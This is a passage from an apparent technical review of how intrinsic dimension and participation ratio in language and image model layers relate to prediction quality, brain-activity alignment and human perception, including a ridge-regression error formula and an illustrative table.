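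Baroni and colleagues used more closely matched sentences to test which kinds of complexity raise the estimates. Sentences that nested clauses using "that" had a higher intrinsic dimension than sentences that listed the same clauses using "and". In five of the six models, the difference appeared during the peak or just before it. They also compared sentences in which an extra clause interrupts the main clause, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", with versions that put the extra clause at the end. The interrupted sentences had the higher dimension up to about the peak, but afterwards the difference disappeared or, in four models, reversed.

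Baroni and colleagues measured only the last token, and they suggest that the reversal happened because the other version ends inside a nested clause. The choice of token can therefore change which sentence looks more complex.

### Whether fewer dimensions mean better learning

Cheng and colleagues also compared the peaks with how well each model predicted the next word. Higher peaks tended to go with better predictions, but the correlation was uncertain (−0.46 with prediction error, p = 0.09). The link between earlier peaks and better predictions was clearer (a correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting point and prediction error, p = 0.01). The 15 data points came from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, so they were not independent. Still, they don't support the idea that better language models have fewer dimensions. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that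 intrinsic dimension was a poor predictor of accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Elmoznino and Bonner review arguments that low-dimensional representations resist noise and ignore irrelevant differences, which helps with a fixed set of categories, and that high-dimensional ones allow a wider range of readouts, which should help with new categories.

They tested the second idea by freezing image networks and teaching a simple readout 50 new categories from 50 photographs each. The readout assigned each new photograph to the category whose average representation was nearest. Networks with a higher participation ratio did substantially better.

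Geometry offers a possible reason. If the members of a category are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions, their typical distance from the centre along any one direction is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt D}$$

If the members of a category are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions, their standard deviation along any one direction is 1/√D, which is 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.1 in 100. If the centres of two categories stay the same distance apart, their members therefore overlap less along the line between them as D increases. Real categories aren't spheres, but Elmoznino and Bonner found that this spread also shrank as the participation ratio rose, when they compared the same layer in networks with the same architecture.

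### Dimension and brain activity in language models

Intrinsic dimension also peaks in the middle layers that best predict people's brain activity. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* compared six language models and three speech models with brain recordings of people listening to stories. Across the language models' layers, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and prediction accuracy was 0.88 for brain scans and 0.83 for electrode recordings. The correlations were much weaker for the speech models, at 0.40 and 0.29.

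The language models' last layers were best at predicting the next word, but the layers that best predicted brain activity were 40% to 70% of the way through the network. This counts against one rival explanation, that the brain and the models both learn by predicting what comes next.

The researchers then tested whether a high dimension is enough by itself to predict brain scans. They gave each word a random vector and computed up to 2,048 random features from it. The correlation with brain scans levelled off at about 0.04 once the intrinsic dimension of these features passed 150. The best layers of the trained models had lower intrinsic dimensions but correlations above 0.1. Training one speech model to predict brain scans raised both the intrinsic dimension of its representations and the amount of information about meaning in them. The researchers conclude that a high dimension results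 from learning rich features of language and does not itself cause good predictions.

Paris and Finn counted far fewer dimensions, about 20 for a podcast. Their count is compatible with these results because it covers the dimensions needed for prediction, not all those a layer occupies. A layer that occupies more dimensions may be more likely to contain the ones needed for prediction.

A similar pattern appears in language models given picture captions. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used models' representations of captions for 906 photographs to predict the brain activity of people who had seen the photographs but not the captions. They also compared these representations with people's judgments of how similar the photographs were. In the two best models, the representations matched both brain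 activity and similarity judgments most closely just after the last phase of high intrinsic dimension, rather than in the layers with the most dimensions.

The best-matching layer also differed between brain areas. The similarities between captions matched the similarities in brain activity best soon after that phase for areas that respond to faces and bodies, but towards the end of the network for areas that respond to places. So no single number of dimensions is likely to identify the best layer for every kind of prediction.

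### High-dimensional models of vision

Elmoznino and Bonner make the strongest case that image models benefit from more dimensions. They used 568 layers, mostly from ResNets, to predict activity in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area that supports object recognition. Layers with a higher participation ratio better predicted responses to new images. This held when they compared the same layer across differently trained networks, so neither depth nor the number of units explains the result. They found a similar relationship in a human object-processing area, but not in monkey V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

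Elmoznino and Bonner attribute the better predictions of high-dimensional models partly to chance. A one-dimensional representation can predict at most one dimension of brain activity, and only if it happens to be the right one. A representation with many dimensions is more likely to include some that match. They point out that high-dimensional models should then do better even if the brain's representations are low-dimensional, so their result doesn't measure the dimensionality of the visual cortex.

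Canatar and colleagues tested 516 layers from 32 image models and found no strong correlation between the participation ratio and prediction error in any of the four brain areas they studied. Their result differs from Elmoznino and Bonner's partly because the two groups prepared the activations differently. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each filter's activations over all positions in the image, to measure the variety of features rather than where they appeared. When Canatar and colleagues did the same, they also found a fairly strong relationship in IT. But averaging generally made the predictions worse, which suggests it removed useful information.

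The choice of models may matter too. Elmoznino and Bonner's result was weaker without averaging, and they warn against comparing participation ratios across very different architectures. Canatar and colleagues' set included convolutional networks and transformers. High dimensionality may therefore help among similar networks, but too little to detect in a mixed group.

### Why the directions matter

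Canatar and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the participation ratio can't determine prediction error. For a ridge readout trained on p images, the expected share of the brain activity's variance that it fails to predict is approximately

$$E(p)=\sum_i W_iE_i(p),\qquad E_i(p)=\frac{\kappa^2}{(1-\gamma)(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

Here the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the model's i-th principal component, and $W_i$ is the share of the brain activity that varies along with that component. κ and γ depend on the eigenvalues, the number of training images and the ridge penalty, but not on the brain data. The readout learns components with large eigenvalues first, so the error is low when most of the brain activity lies along those components. Canatar and colleagues call this alignment.

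The points with eigenvalues of 90, 9 and 1 show how much alignment can matter. With ten training images and a ridge penalty of about 7.6, κ is 10 and γ is about 0.20. These figures are only an illustration, because the formula is meant for larger datasets.

| Component that the brain activity follows | Participation ratio of the model | Share of variance not predicted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.22 | 0.02% |
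| Second | 1.22 | 1.3% |
| Third | 1.22 | 31% |

To see which factor mattered in real networks, Canatar and colleagues combined the eigenvalues of one network with the alignment of another and calculated the prediction error. For IT, they used a trained and an untrained ResNet-50. The two networks' eigenvalues were quite different, but the trained network's alignment gave a much lower error with either set. Training had therefore improved the predictions mainly by changing which directions had high variance, rather than how many did.

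The eigenvalues mattered more for V1. When Canatar and colleagues combined eigenvalues and alignments from early and late layers, the early layers' eigenvalues gave lower errors with either alignment. However, the V1 data came from only 135 texture images, and a different set would have changed the eigenvalues.

### Structure that people can see

The count could also be low because people respond only to the few components with the most variance. Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, tested this with components of brain activity instead of a network's activations. They applied PCA to scans of one person who had viewed thousands of photographs. For each component tested, other people saw one group of photographs from an extreme of that component and another chosen at random, and picked the group whose photographs seemed more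 similar to each other.

The researchers tested 40 of the first 100 components in two online experiments, with 80 and 74 participants. For 18 of the components, people chose the group of photographs from the component's extreme more often than chance. These 18 were spread across the whole range, even though the first few components held most of the variance. Some were easy to describe, such as the sixth, which grouped human and animal faces. The photographs for the 90th had no obvious theme, but people chose that group reliably.

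A test that kept only the top ten components would therefore have missed distinctions that people can perceive. But perceiving a pattern in a group of extreme examples is easier than using it in everyday judgments. People could see the pattern in a component's extreme examples even if that component had almost no effect on their similarity ratings or odd-one-out choices for ordinary photographs. Testing this would require collecting those judgments for photographs that differ mainly along the smaller components.
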